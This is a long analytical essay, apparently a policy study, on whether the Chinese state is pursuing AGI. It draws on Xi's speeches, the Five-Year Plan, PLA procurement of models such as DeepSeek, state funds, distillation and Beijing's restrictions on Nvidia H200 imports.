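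At about the same time, Beijing was dismissing American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*. Beijing wanted officials reading the CAC's magazine to take AI's dangers seriously, but did not want foreigners to use those dangers as a reason to slow China down.

For premise 3, the September article is the best public evidence so far that someone near the top of the Chinese state regards particular frontier models, in this case American ones, as instruments of power. States often build a weapon because they fear a rival's, but they can also respond by repairing their networks.

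### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speeches of 2026

Beijing had connected AI with national strength by July 2017, when the State Council's AI plan called it a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for AI to support military command and defence equipment, and also to help keep society stable, so it covered both kinds of security. But it came out more than five years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that its drafters valued anything like today's frontier models.

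The plan's monetary targets were for industry, including a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030. In July 2026 Xi said that the core industries of the "smart economy" had already passed 1 trillion yuan. If the two categories are roughly the same, which is uncertain, China reached that target about four years early.

The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert lectures and Xi then sets out the conclusions. At the session on AI in October 2018, Xi called the technology an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition, and a strategic resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. Both Amodei and the sceptics could cite this sentence, Amodei for the part about global competition and the sceptics for the part about industry and productivity. *新思想引领新征程丨人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026), published on the state broadcaster's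 website, 央视网, still quoted it in July 2026.

The Politburo returned to AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Xi asked for progress in innovation, industry and applications together, for better regulation, and for China to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI, according to CCTV+'s *Xi Outlines Main Directions for Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). Four days later in Shanghai, Xi visited a centre for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. He told the staff that their work was part of building China into a strong country and that "the hope lies in all of you". This is Xi's most direct public remark connecting large models with national strength, although leaders commonly say such things on factory visits.

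On 20 January 2026 Xi spoke to ministers at the Central Party School, the Party's academy for senior officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping definisce l'AI una svolta epocale per la Cina*. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* reports that he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", compared it to the industrial revolution, and asked for a whole-of-nation effort to remove the bottlenecks in Chinese technology. Xi also grouped AI with quantum computing and biotechnology, and warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Both accounts are second-hand and come from computing sites, so the exact wording is weak evidence. Still, Xi might have worried less about provinces overspending on AI if he thought a race to AGI would decide China's future.

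On 17 July, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time since it began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). He described AI as a new engine of growth that is moving from the digital world into the physical one (习, 2026, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*). He compared it to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. He offered other countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

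Xi said that AI must not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctive cultures of different countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). China polices chatbots to protect its ideology and could easily cite that principle abroad. Xi also complained about "overstretching the national security concept", a criticism aimed at American export controls, though his own security doctrine covers twenty fields.

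The speeches to officials are better evidence than the one in Shanghai, and they support a general version of premise 3. China's leaders have said since at least 2017 that AI matters to the country's strength and to its competition with others, so what Amodei predicted would happen "sooner or later" had already happened when he said it. The speeches contain little sign that leaders think a few very powerful models matter more than millions of ordinary uses.

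### Where the state's money goes

Spending is stronger evidence of priorities than speeches, and most of the money in the large central funds goes to chips. Beijing set up the third phase of the national chip fund in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The national AI industry fund of January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That same month, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year.

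A fund of $8 billion, spread over several years and many companies, can help a dozen developers but can't pay for a national attempt at AGI. The comparison with Microsoft is a little unfair, because the two funds don't include money from local governments and state banks, subsidised electricity or whatever the PLA spends in secret. Anthropic was right that state investment in AI and semiconductors runs to tens of billions of dollars, but semiconductors account for most of what can be counted. This spending fits a government that fears American control of its supplies, and it would look much the same whether or not that government wanted AGI.

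### What the PLA has bought and what it uses

Reports about the PLA and language models often conflate several kinds of evidence. A research paper shows that someone in the military has experimented with a model. A procurement notice shows that a unit wants to buy a system, and a contract award shows that it has chosen a supplier. None of these proves that soldiers use the system or that it works.

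The best-known research case is ChatBIT, a model built to answer military questions. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted it from an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model. They trained it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model. Reuters couldn't establish whether any unit had used it.

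Reuters found in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's model, but this display doesn't establish that any unit uses the vehicle. Anthropic cites purchases of this kind to support its claim that the PLA buys commercial Chinese models. They do show demand, which grew quickly after R1 appeared.

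Confirmed everyday use is rarer and more mundane. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA hospital had approved installing a DeepSeek model to suggest treatment plans to doctors. Although the hospital is military, any civilian hospital might use the model in the same way.

Public tenders leave out secret projects, so there may be much more that outsiders can't see, and the PLA's interest probably looks more mundane than it is. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them. Such a platform would still be preparation for attacks, and the documents don't make clear whether language models were involved.

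A purchase also doesn't show that a developer works for the army. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a contractor could sell the PLA a system built on them without telling the company. Buying a model that a private company made for other reasons is also very different from funding the development of a more powerful one. The public record contains many such purchases but hardly any such funding.

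### One priority among many

Seventeen days after Chen's September article, People's Daily published *以高水平安全护航高质量发展行稳致远* (金, 2026), a long review of China's security. It begins with food, reporting that China has over 500 kilograms of grain per person and feeds nearly a fifth of the world's people on 9% of its farmland. It then turns to energy, supply chains, jobs, pensions and housing. It mentions chips only in a phrase about breakthroughs. AI appears in part of one sentence near the end, after drones and biosecurity, in connection with laws, ethics and the effect of new technology on employment.

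The Party's proposals for the new Five-Year Plan name AI as one of ten "emerging fields" in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities, according to 光明日报's *加强新兴领域国家安全能力建设* (2026). AI is listed third, after networks and data and before biology, ecology, nuclear matters, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low-altitude airspace.

Xi's travels are another rough guide to his priorities. CCTV+ reported that in 2025 he visited the foundation model centre in Shanghai, but also a steelworks in Liaoning, a bearing factory in Henan and a valve maker in Shanxi, and spoke at each about the importance of manufacturing. Cowhig's summary of the "AI+" initiative lists six headings, none of them military: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Chen, too, credits Xi with an "application-oriented" approach to AI.

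This evidence has limits. The absence of the PLA from "AI+" proves very little, because a government doesn't publish its military plans in an initiative about hospitals and smart homes. Similarly, a review meant to reassure newspaper readers about their security will naturally start with grain. The new Five-Year Plan also mentions AI much more often than its predecessor did.

More importantly, an industrial tool can be a source of national power. 金 boasts that China accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing and has led the world for 16 years, and treats this as a matter of security. Leaders who think of strength this way can sincerely believe that AI will decide the contest with the United States because it will help Chinese factories make better ships and cheaper batteries.

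## Whether the pursuit of national power leads to AGI

Even a leader who badly wants national power may not want AGI, because they may expect AI to strengthen China through better ships and cheaper batteries instead. Amodei's last two premises are meant to show why the pursuit of power would still lead to AGI. Premise 4 is that a state that sees AI as a source of power will at least try whatever works best, and premise 5 is that AGI could be what works best. Specialists who read the same Chinese documents disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, partly because they translate one term differently.

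### A term with two meanings

The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* adds *tongyong*, meaning general or universal, to the ordinary Chinese words for artificial intelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the ambiguity isn't worth arguing about. In an interview with Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they traced the term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. CSET's translators are more cautious. In a note to one Chinese article, they accepted that the term can mean either AGI or "general purpose AI" and chose the second for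 that text.

Officials may not mean by the term what Pei Wang intended, so each official use has to be read in context. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 uses it once, in a passing reference to research on mathematical models and theories, according to Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026). At the time, Chinese leaders mostly thought of AI as a set of applications such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, as the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) explains. They probably didn't mean one item in a research list as a commitment to human-level machines.

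In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to developing general AI, build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time the published summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted such systems. But the meeting was about the economy. The surrounding passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, deals with industry, technological self-reliance and electric vehicles.

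State newspapers then explained what the term meant. Chan and other sceptics cite an article in *People's Daily* that contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which does only particular tasks. They infer that the Politburo wanted versatile software and wasn't thinking of a machine to rival the human mind. But the passage Chan quotes also calls general AI "strong AI", a traditional name for human-like machine intelligence, and says it can draw inferences as a person does. The *Economic Daily*, which Heide cites, listed autonomy and creativity among its features. These descriptions go well beyond a versatile chatbot but fall short of Amodei's "country of geniuses".

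The most recent document to use the term is the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (March 2026). Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, commits the government to "explore development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The same sentence first encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles pictures and sound as well as text), agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines.

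The next sentence supports the modest translation, because it uses *tongyong* again in promoting "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. A box on frontier research also uses the word to describe a universal quantum computer, as opposed to a special-purpose one. But Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so exploring paths towards them would be strange. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency, translated the term as "artificial general intelligence". AGI is probably the better translation for this clause.

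The mention of AGI in China's five-year plan doesn't show that it is a high priority. Johanna Costigan, who prefers the term "general-purpose", told DigiChina that the government's 2026 annual work report didn't mention AGI, and that the plan treats it as worth researching but doesn't stake the country's future on it. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) pointed out that the AGI clause takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Chapter 8 of the plan promises "extraordinary measures" for chips, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not for AGI, which suggests that Beijing wants those technologies more urgently.

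### The case that Beijing seeks AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) argues that the Party pursues frontier AI research and widespread use together. Selling AI to factories and hospitals brings growth and public support now, while research gives China a powerful technology that foreigners can't cut off. If so, the state's enthusiasm for applications isn't evidence that it lacks interest in AGI.

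Many of Johnson's examples are local. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest in December 2023 that drew over 120 companies, and a few days later Anhui co-hosted one with more than 300 teams. Some of those teams could win subsidies by bringing their projects to Anhui. These events look like ordinary competition for investment. Chan finds that local policies use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and, under either name, support the same things, such as computing, data and applications.

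Johnson is less careful with the central documents. He counts the industry ministry's plans for "general large models" in manufacturing as evidence of AGI policy, and finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that didn't contain the term. He also leaves out the Politburo's April 2023 readout, which would have helped his case more than either, and says almost nothing about how much money the AGI programmes received.

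The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is much better evidence. The city government and the science ministry backed its creation in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core human cognitive abilities, which is a more ambitious goal than better office software, however the Chinese term is translated. By the low standard of premise 4, China was trying to build AGI three years before Amodei's interview.

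*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a larger effort in central China. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for general AI that would serve the city's industry. The next year, a second group, led by Peking University with Zhu as chief scientist, set up an institute there to build a "social simulator". Its developers want to model a virtual society of millions of people, use it to predict the effects of government decisions, and let the AI learn from the results.

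The approach rests on embodiment, the idea that a machine becomes generally intelligent by acting in a real or simulated environment, as a child does, rather than by reading more text. The developers also want to give the AI values that keep its behaviour in line with the Party's needs. Widespread use would help train the system, because each factory or city service that adopted it would give it more experience. An adoption target could therefore be part of an effort to build AGI, though some sceptics treat such a target as proof that Beijing isn't interested in it.

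But Wuhan doesn't have the computers for an American-style attempt. Its main AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, in September 2024. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take that centre about 40 years at full speed. Hannas and colleagues expected all of the city's centres together to reach 30 exaflops in 2025. At that speed, the same training would take a little over six months if the centres ran constantly and did nothing else.

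Embodiment is supposed to need less data and computing, so these figures don't refute it, though no embodied system has come close to the abilities of the best language models. Wuhan is good evidence that state-funded scientists want AGI and that officials will give them a city to experiment in. But the leadership can support a long shot like this without believing it will work.

### The case that it does not

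The main targets of the state's "AI Plus" initiative are for the use of AI, such as the 2027 goal for agents in industry. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets a target of more than 90% uptake of new AI devices and agents by 2030. The Five-Year Plan's call to seize the "commanding heights" of AI refers to AI's industrial application. The plan's box on AI Plus covers crop breeding, power grid control, tutoring and diagnosis in local clinics, but it has no target for how capable the best Chinese model should be.

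Kyle Chan of Brookings offers three reasons for Beijing's lack of interest in a race to AGI. Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI, and their documents give no timelines for a sudden leap in ability. They don't seem to think that whoever builds it first will win everything. And they treat AI as they treated the internet, as a technology to spread through the economy, which was the aim of a 2015 initiative called "Internet Plus". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, disagrees somewhat with the last point, and thinks Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. But Beijing can expect a lot from AI without expecting AGI, and the bets Arcesati describes are on things such as robots and brain-computer interfaces.

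Some Chinese scientists think a late start is only a small disadvantage. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works. A government that believes this can let American companies fund the failed attempts. It might want AGI and still see no point in racing for it. Premise 5 would then hold without leading to the contest that Amodei now expects by default.

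In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University who often talks to officials at China's economic planning agency, compares the American approach to a Daoist seeking immortality. He says Americans expect the model to have a moment of enlightenment and become a god. Di wants China to sell practical AI cheaply to developing countries, at a loss if necessary, until they depend on it. This is still a plan for defeating the United States, so a person can reject the AGI race while being interested in national power.

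ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue, set in early 2025, between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer cites the Politburo's readout, DeepSeek's meetings with Xi and Premier Li Qiang, and an article in which Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi, wrote that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. The Skeptic replies that officials meet many companies, and that after Li's meeting with DeepSeek's founder the government's work report contained little on AI beyond AI Plus and AI-enabled phones and computers. The industry ministry invited bids for "AGI" projects, but with data centres of only 1,024 chips, and it put AGI in the same programme as the metaverse.

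ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate because it found no national AGI project, no centralised resources and no sign that senior officials expect AGI soon. That judgement was fair, but some of the evidence is now out of date. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. By July 2026 Zhipu was worth about $65 billion, so a lack of private money is now a much weaker argument for the Skeptic.

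Chan anticipated the objection that Beijing might be racing in secret, and listed what a racing government would do. It would buy as many American chips as it could, take over companies' data centres to pool their computing power, and discourage developers from publishing their weights. Chan saw none of this in February 2026. The commerce ministry's draft export rules of October might be a step towards keeping models in China, depending on how officials define the export of a model, but the data centres still have many different owners.

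Neither camp can see classified military spending. The Believer also tends to leave out the size of the programmes, and the Skeptic tends to leave out that a state can spread one kind of AI while funding research into another. On the public evidence, China is making a small-scale effort to build AGI, and its leaders are putting most of their effort into something else.

### How a state could seek power and rank AGI low

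In Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory, a technology as general as electricity most benefits the country that adopts it most widely, even if another country invented it. That country most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to thousands of different uses. Ding disputes an older theory that a country becomes a great power by dominating the newest industries and taking the profits before its rivals catch up.

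Ding bases the theory on three industrial revolutions. Eighteenth-century Britain had unusually many mechanics who could build and repair machinery, though other countries had inventors too. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals and in much of science, but American manufacturers did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses later benefited more from computers.

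Suppose the country with the best AI raises productivity by 20% wherever people use it, but only a tenth of its economy does so. Its total gain is 2%. If a rival with a slightly worse model raises productivity by 15% in half of its economy, it gains 7.5%. To match that by improving its model alone, the leader would need one that raised its users' productivity by 75%.

On this theory, AI Plus is a sensible strategy for national power. It addresses the weakness Ding sees in China, its slow adoption of tools such as cloud computing. The Five-Year Plan also promises exceptional efforts to expand university courses in AI and chips, which would train the people Ding considers most important. Nobody has shown that officials got these ideas from Ding, and they could have reached them independently.

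If Ding is right, premise 4 can be true and premise 5 false.

### AI that does the research

The main reply is that AGI would break the historical pattern. Unlike electricity, an AI able to do AI research could help build its own successor, which would be even better at research. Chan reports that many people in Washington fear this process and believe that the country where it began would quickly overturn the balance of power.

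Delay would matter far more if AI sped up research. At the ordinary pace of progress, a country six months behind is missing six months of improvements. If AI made research in the leading country ten times faster, it would be missing five years' worth. AI might also remove the bottleneck in Ding's theory, because a country short of engineers could have AI do the work of adapting AI to each factory and office.

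The reply has weak points, because the pattern breaks only if the acceleration is large and the advantage is hard to copy. Faster software research doesn't speed up building power stations or retraining soldiers as much, and AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If a rival can learn the leader's discoveries from published papers, stolen files or the model's own answers, five years' worth of progress could give a lead of only a few months.

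Premise 5 depends as much on what Beijing believes about this as on what is true. Chinese leaders have certainly had the chance to hear the idea. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted in a public talk that AI would move beyond AGI to a superintelligence that improves itself. If the Politburo came to agree with Wu, it would start to see its present emphasis on factories as a mistake, and it could change that policy much faster than it could train a generation of technicians. But the Politburo's published statements so far contain no such prediction. The readout of its April 2025 session on AI mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, as one of DigiChina's contributors noted.

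### What Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies are much more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", and used the English letters, which avoids the problem of translation. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot for its mission to reach AGI. The heads of Zhipu and MiniMax have set the same goal. Chan named only Liang and Wu in the Brookings article, but had listed all five in Chan's own newsletter that February.

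Wu and Liang have reasons for their interest in AGI that differ from Beijing's and do not depend on rivalry between states. Wu has explained Alibaba's interest in terms of wages, which he estimates make up half of the world's economic output. A machine that could do most human work would therefore create the largest industry in the world. Liang's motives appear to be more scientific, and he has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits and hesitate to back real innovation.

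Some of the talk about AGI is also marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being full of bubbles, and calls "AGI" a business buzzword in that setting. Not every company shares the goal of building AGI. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Chinese labs generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). This definition is practical, but a machine that met it would be close to AGI in Amodei's sense.

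Johnson uses Wu's prediction as evidence that the Party-state considers AGI attainable, which confuses a company's opinion with the government's. But the boundary between company and state is getting less clear. Asia Society reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and expects the state to secure its long-term future.

A state could therefore end up paying for AGI without having decided to seek it. Officials might support DeepSeek because they want a national champion, cheap software for factories and independence from American suppliers, while Liang spent the money on pursuing AGI. Amodei's conclusion would then come true because a company wanted AGI, and the government, in seeking power, would only have funded it.

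### A preference or a shortage of chips

Beijing may emphasise AI applications because China lacks the chips for an AGI race. The comparison so far rests on the assumption that Beijing prefers applications, but a government without enough chips has good reason to promote AI in hospitals and factories, whether or not it would pursue AGI if it had more.

The difference in spending is enormous. The figures come from Brookings and from ChinaTalk's debate, and the yearly amounts for China are simple averages.

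| Spender | Commitment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | AI spending announced for 2026 | $650 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Intended yearly spending, as of early 2025 | $100 billion |
| Bank of China | $140 billion over five years for the whole AI industry, including robots and new materials | $28 billion |
| Alibaba | $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware | $17.5 billion |

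On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much in 2026 as Alibaba had committed per year. The Bank of China's programme includes loans and insurance, so much of it isn't money a lab can simply spend. But spending alone doesn't reveal a preference, because American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

Beijing's city officials complained of a shortage of computing power as soon as they took an interest in general AI. Heide describes two city plans from May 2023 that treated the need as urgent. They proposed to pool Alibaba's cloud with a public supercomputing centre, give priority to developers of large models, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. These plans are the best evidence that scarcity interfered with something officials wanted to do.

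Developers have adapted to the shortage. DeepSeek and others have redesigned their models to use only part of the network for each word, or to compare each word with fewer of the others. Moonshot trains its model to run with 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which cuts the memory for a trillion weights from about 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. Brookings points out that such methods help labs compete with less computing power and let customers run models on cheaper machines. These methods would make sense both for a company that wanted AGI and for one that only wanted to sell chatbots.

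Washington has since tightened the limits. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Computing is a serious constraint for Moonshot, which has the best open-weight model. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

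Chip scarcity is a weaker excuse for the state. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. A tenth of them would have been enough for a cluster of 100,000, about the size of the largest American ones at the time. Instead the chips went to many smaller data centres, a good number of them half idle. Many of the chips were probably worse than those American labs used, and linking so many together is difficult. But leaders convinced that AGI would decide their future could have ordered someone to try to build such a cluster.

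Beijing is building a national computing network that sends customers' work to whichever data centres have spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a response to export controls, since it gets more use out of the chips China has. The network works well for thousands of small customers but is poorly suited to training one enormous model, which needs its chips close together. So although a chip shortage explains why Beijing wants to waste less capacity, it doesn't explain why Beijing prefers to share that capacity in a way that favours small customers.

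The "extraordinary measures" for chips and the state's chip funds fit both explanations, so the absence of AGI from the list of measures is weaker evidence than it first appears. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because although Beijing was emphasising applications in 2017, five years before the main export controls, hardly any government was thinking about AGI then.

The chip shortage probably explains much of what the developers do, but the state is probably acting mostly on its own preferences. Liang and Yang say they want AGI and would presumably use more chips to pursue it. Beijing has had enough chips for at least one serious attempt but hasn't concentrated them. If this explanation is right, more chips could bring a Chinese AGI project closer even if the Politburo never changed its mind.

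### How much distillation explains

Distillation might partly make up for this shortage by letting Chinese labs get close to the frontier with less computing power than the leader needed. If they rely on it heavily, their small training runs are weak evidence that their ambitions are modest.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, which is closer to Brookings's estimate. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks as a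 standard technique.

More important for premise 5, distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. It suits a country content to follow a few months behind, but it can't by itself take that country to AGI first. Heavy reliance on it would thus support Chan's view that China isn't racing to be first. An American company could also shut out such a follower by not releasing its strongest model to the public.

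### What would tell preference and scarcity apart

Total spending can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that China will spend less than America on giant clusters. It is more informative to look at what happens when the supply of chips changes, because officials and companies then have to decide how to reallocate them.

| Event | If Beijing prefers applications | If scarcity is holding back an AGI effort |
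|---|---|---|
| Good chips become plentiful | Most serve factories, hospitals and paying customers | Much of the new supply goes into a few huge training runs |
| Chips become scarcer | Officials protect existing services and let the labs slow down | Officials move chips from other users to the labs |
| China builds very large clusters | Many customers share them | One or two labs use them for months at a time |
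| American models become harder to distil | The state accepts a wider gap | The state pays for far more computing to close it |

The Five-Year Plan includes a promise to study whether to build "ultra-large" computing clusters, so the third of these events may not be far off. A decision to build them would be little evidence of a push for AGI until it was clear who would use them. A company's choice is also not necessarily the state's. If Alibaba bought 100,000 chips and trained a single model on them, that would confirm Wu's ambitions, but it would be evidence about Beijing only if officials had supplied the chips or given up other uses for them.

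The new American rule may test how Chinese officials respond when chips are scarce. If Moonshot loses the chips it rents abroad, officials could give it domestic chips that would otherwise serve cloud customers, or let it release models less often. A test with a larger supply has already begun, because Washington relaxed its controls on one of Nvidia's better chips and Beijing then limited the number that Chinese companies could import.

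## What Beijing did when control and capability conflicted

When Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's chips, Chinese labs lost time. A choice that requires giving something up is better evidence of priorities than a speech, because any official can claim to value both development and security. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, proposed a rule for predicting such choices: China's leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they think the country is technologically weak, and tighten it again when they think it is strong.

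### Four periods since 2017

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America or ahead | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI |
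| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Undecided |

In the second period, Beijing stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition at the time, and many in the Party believed China had caught up in AI, until ChatGPT showed that it hadn't. Regulators then softened their 2023 draft rules, and the government put off a comprehensive AI law. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the new rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase from Party circles.

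If the account is right, Beijing will relax rules that slow companies down while China is catching up, tolerate risks it would otherwise suppress, and let developers buy the best foreign equipment they can get. It should then take these freedoms back as the gap closes.

The prediction has been less clear since 2025. Singer and Sheehan think policy is driven by confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy, which moved together until DeepSeek's success. By mid-2025 Chinese models were close to the frontier, but the economy was weak and venture funding for AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year. Singer and Sheehan didn't forecast which factor would matter more. The record also covers only three completed periods, and the pandemic or Xi's growing control of the Party could explain the crackdown just as well as technological confidence does.

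A bigger difficulty is that "control" covers two things. Singer and Sheehan count both the labelling of AI-generated content and the confiscation of engineers' passports as signs of tightening. Labelling helps the state manage what people in China read, which is mostly about political security, while confiscating passports helps it keep technology away from foreigners, which is mostly about external security. If Beijing tightened only the second kind of control, Amodei's argument would be stronger.

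### Refusing Nvidia's chips

In August 2025 Beijing effectively blocked sales of the H20, a weak Nvidia chip that Washington allowed into China, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. A month later it reportedly banned purchases of another, the RTX Pro 6000D. The second ban did little harm to Chinese companies, since few seem to have wanted the chip.

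Beijing gave up much more by restricting the H200, which performs about six times as well as the H20. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January 2026, Chinese officials told customs agents not to let it in and told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. The companies had already ordered more than two million of the chips, worth some $54 billion at about $27,000 each, though Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

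Running together, 200,000 H200s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about ten weeks, which gives a rough idea of what the labs lost. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so at 40% of that speed they would do 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. No Chinese company has reported a training run even a tenth as large as Grok 4's.

Beijing put the labs at this disadvantage to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Officials considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set share of domestic chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). They never defined "necessary", which left them free to relax the rule if Chinese models fell too far behind.

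Some of this may have been bargaining. Trump was due in Beijing in April, and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that Beijing was testing how far it could get Washington to dismantle its technology controls. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* had interpreted the 2025 ban as bargaining too. Huawei was promising a cluster of more than 520,000 new chips, while analysts expected China's main memory maker to supply enough advanced memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 chips of an older model. China was also asking Washington to relax its controls on that memory, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it had enough good chips.

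But the restrictions lasted too long to be only a bluff. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reported that Beijing was still refusing most purchases in the spring, and quoted Trump's explanation that "they want to develop their own". Beijing partly relented in July. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that it was considering allowing about 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the government wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

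The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. The restrictions may have tightened again since. *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong* (Mark, 2026), a blog post, cites a November Reuters report that 600,000 of the chips were held up in Hong Kong, but a blog is a weak source for such a large claim.

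Beijing accepted being weaker in the short term to become stronger later, as a government might if it expected the contest over AI to last decades. A government that thought AGI would decide everything within two years would be unlikely to have kept its best labs short of training chips for half a year. The episode therefore counts against the idea that Beijing is racing for AGI, even though its motive was national power and had nothing to do with what chatbots say.

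### Passports, families and the sale of Manus

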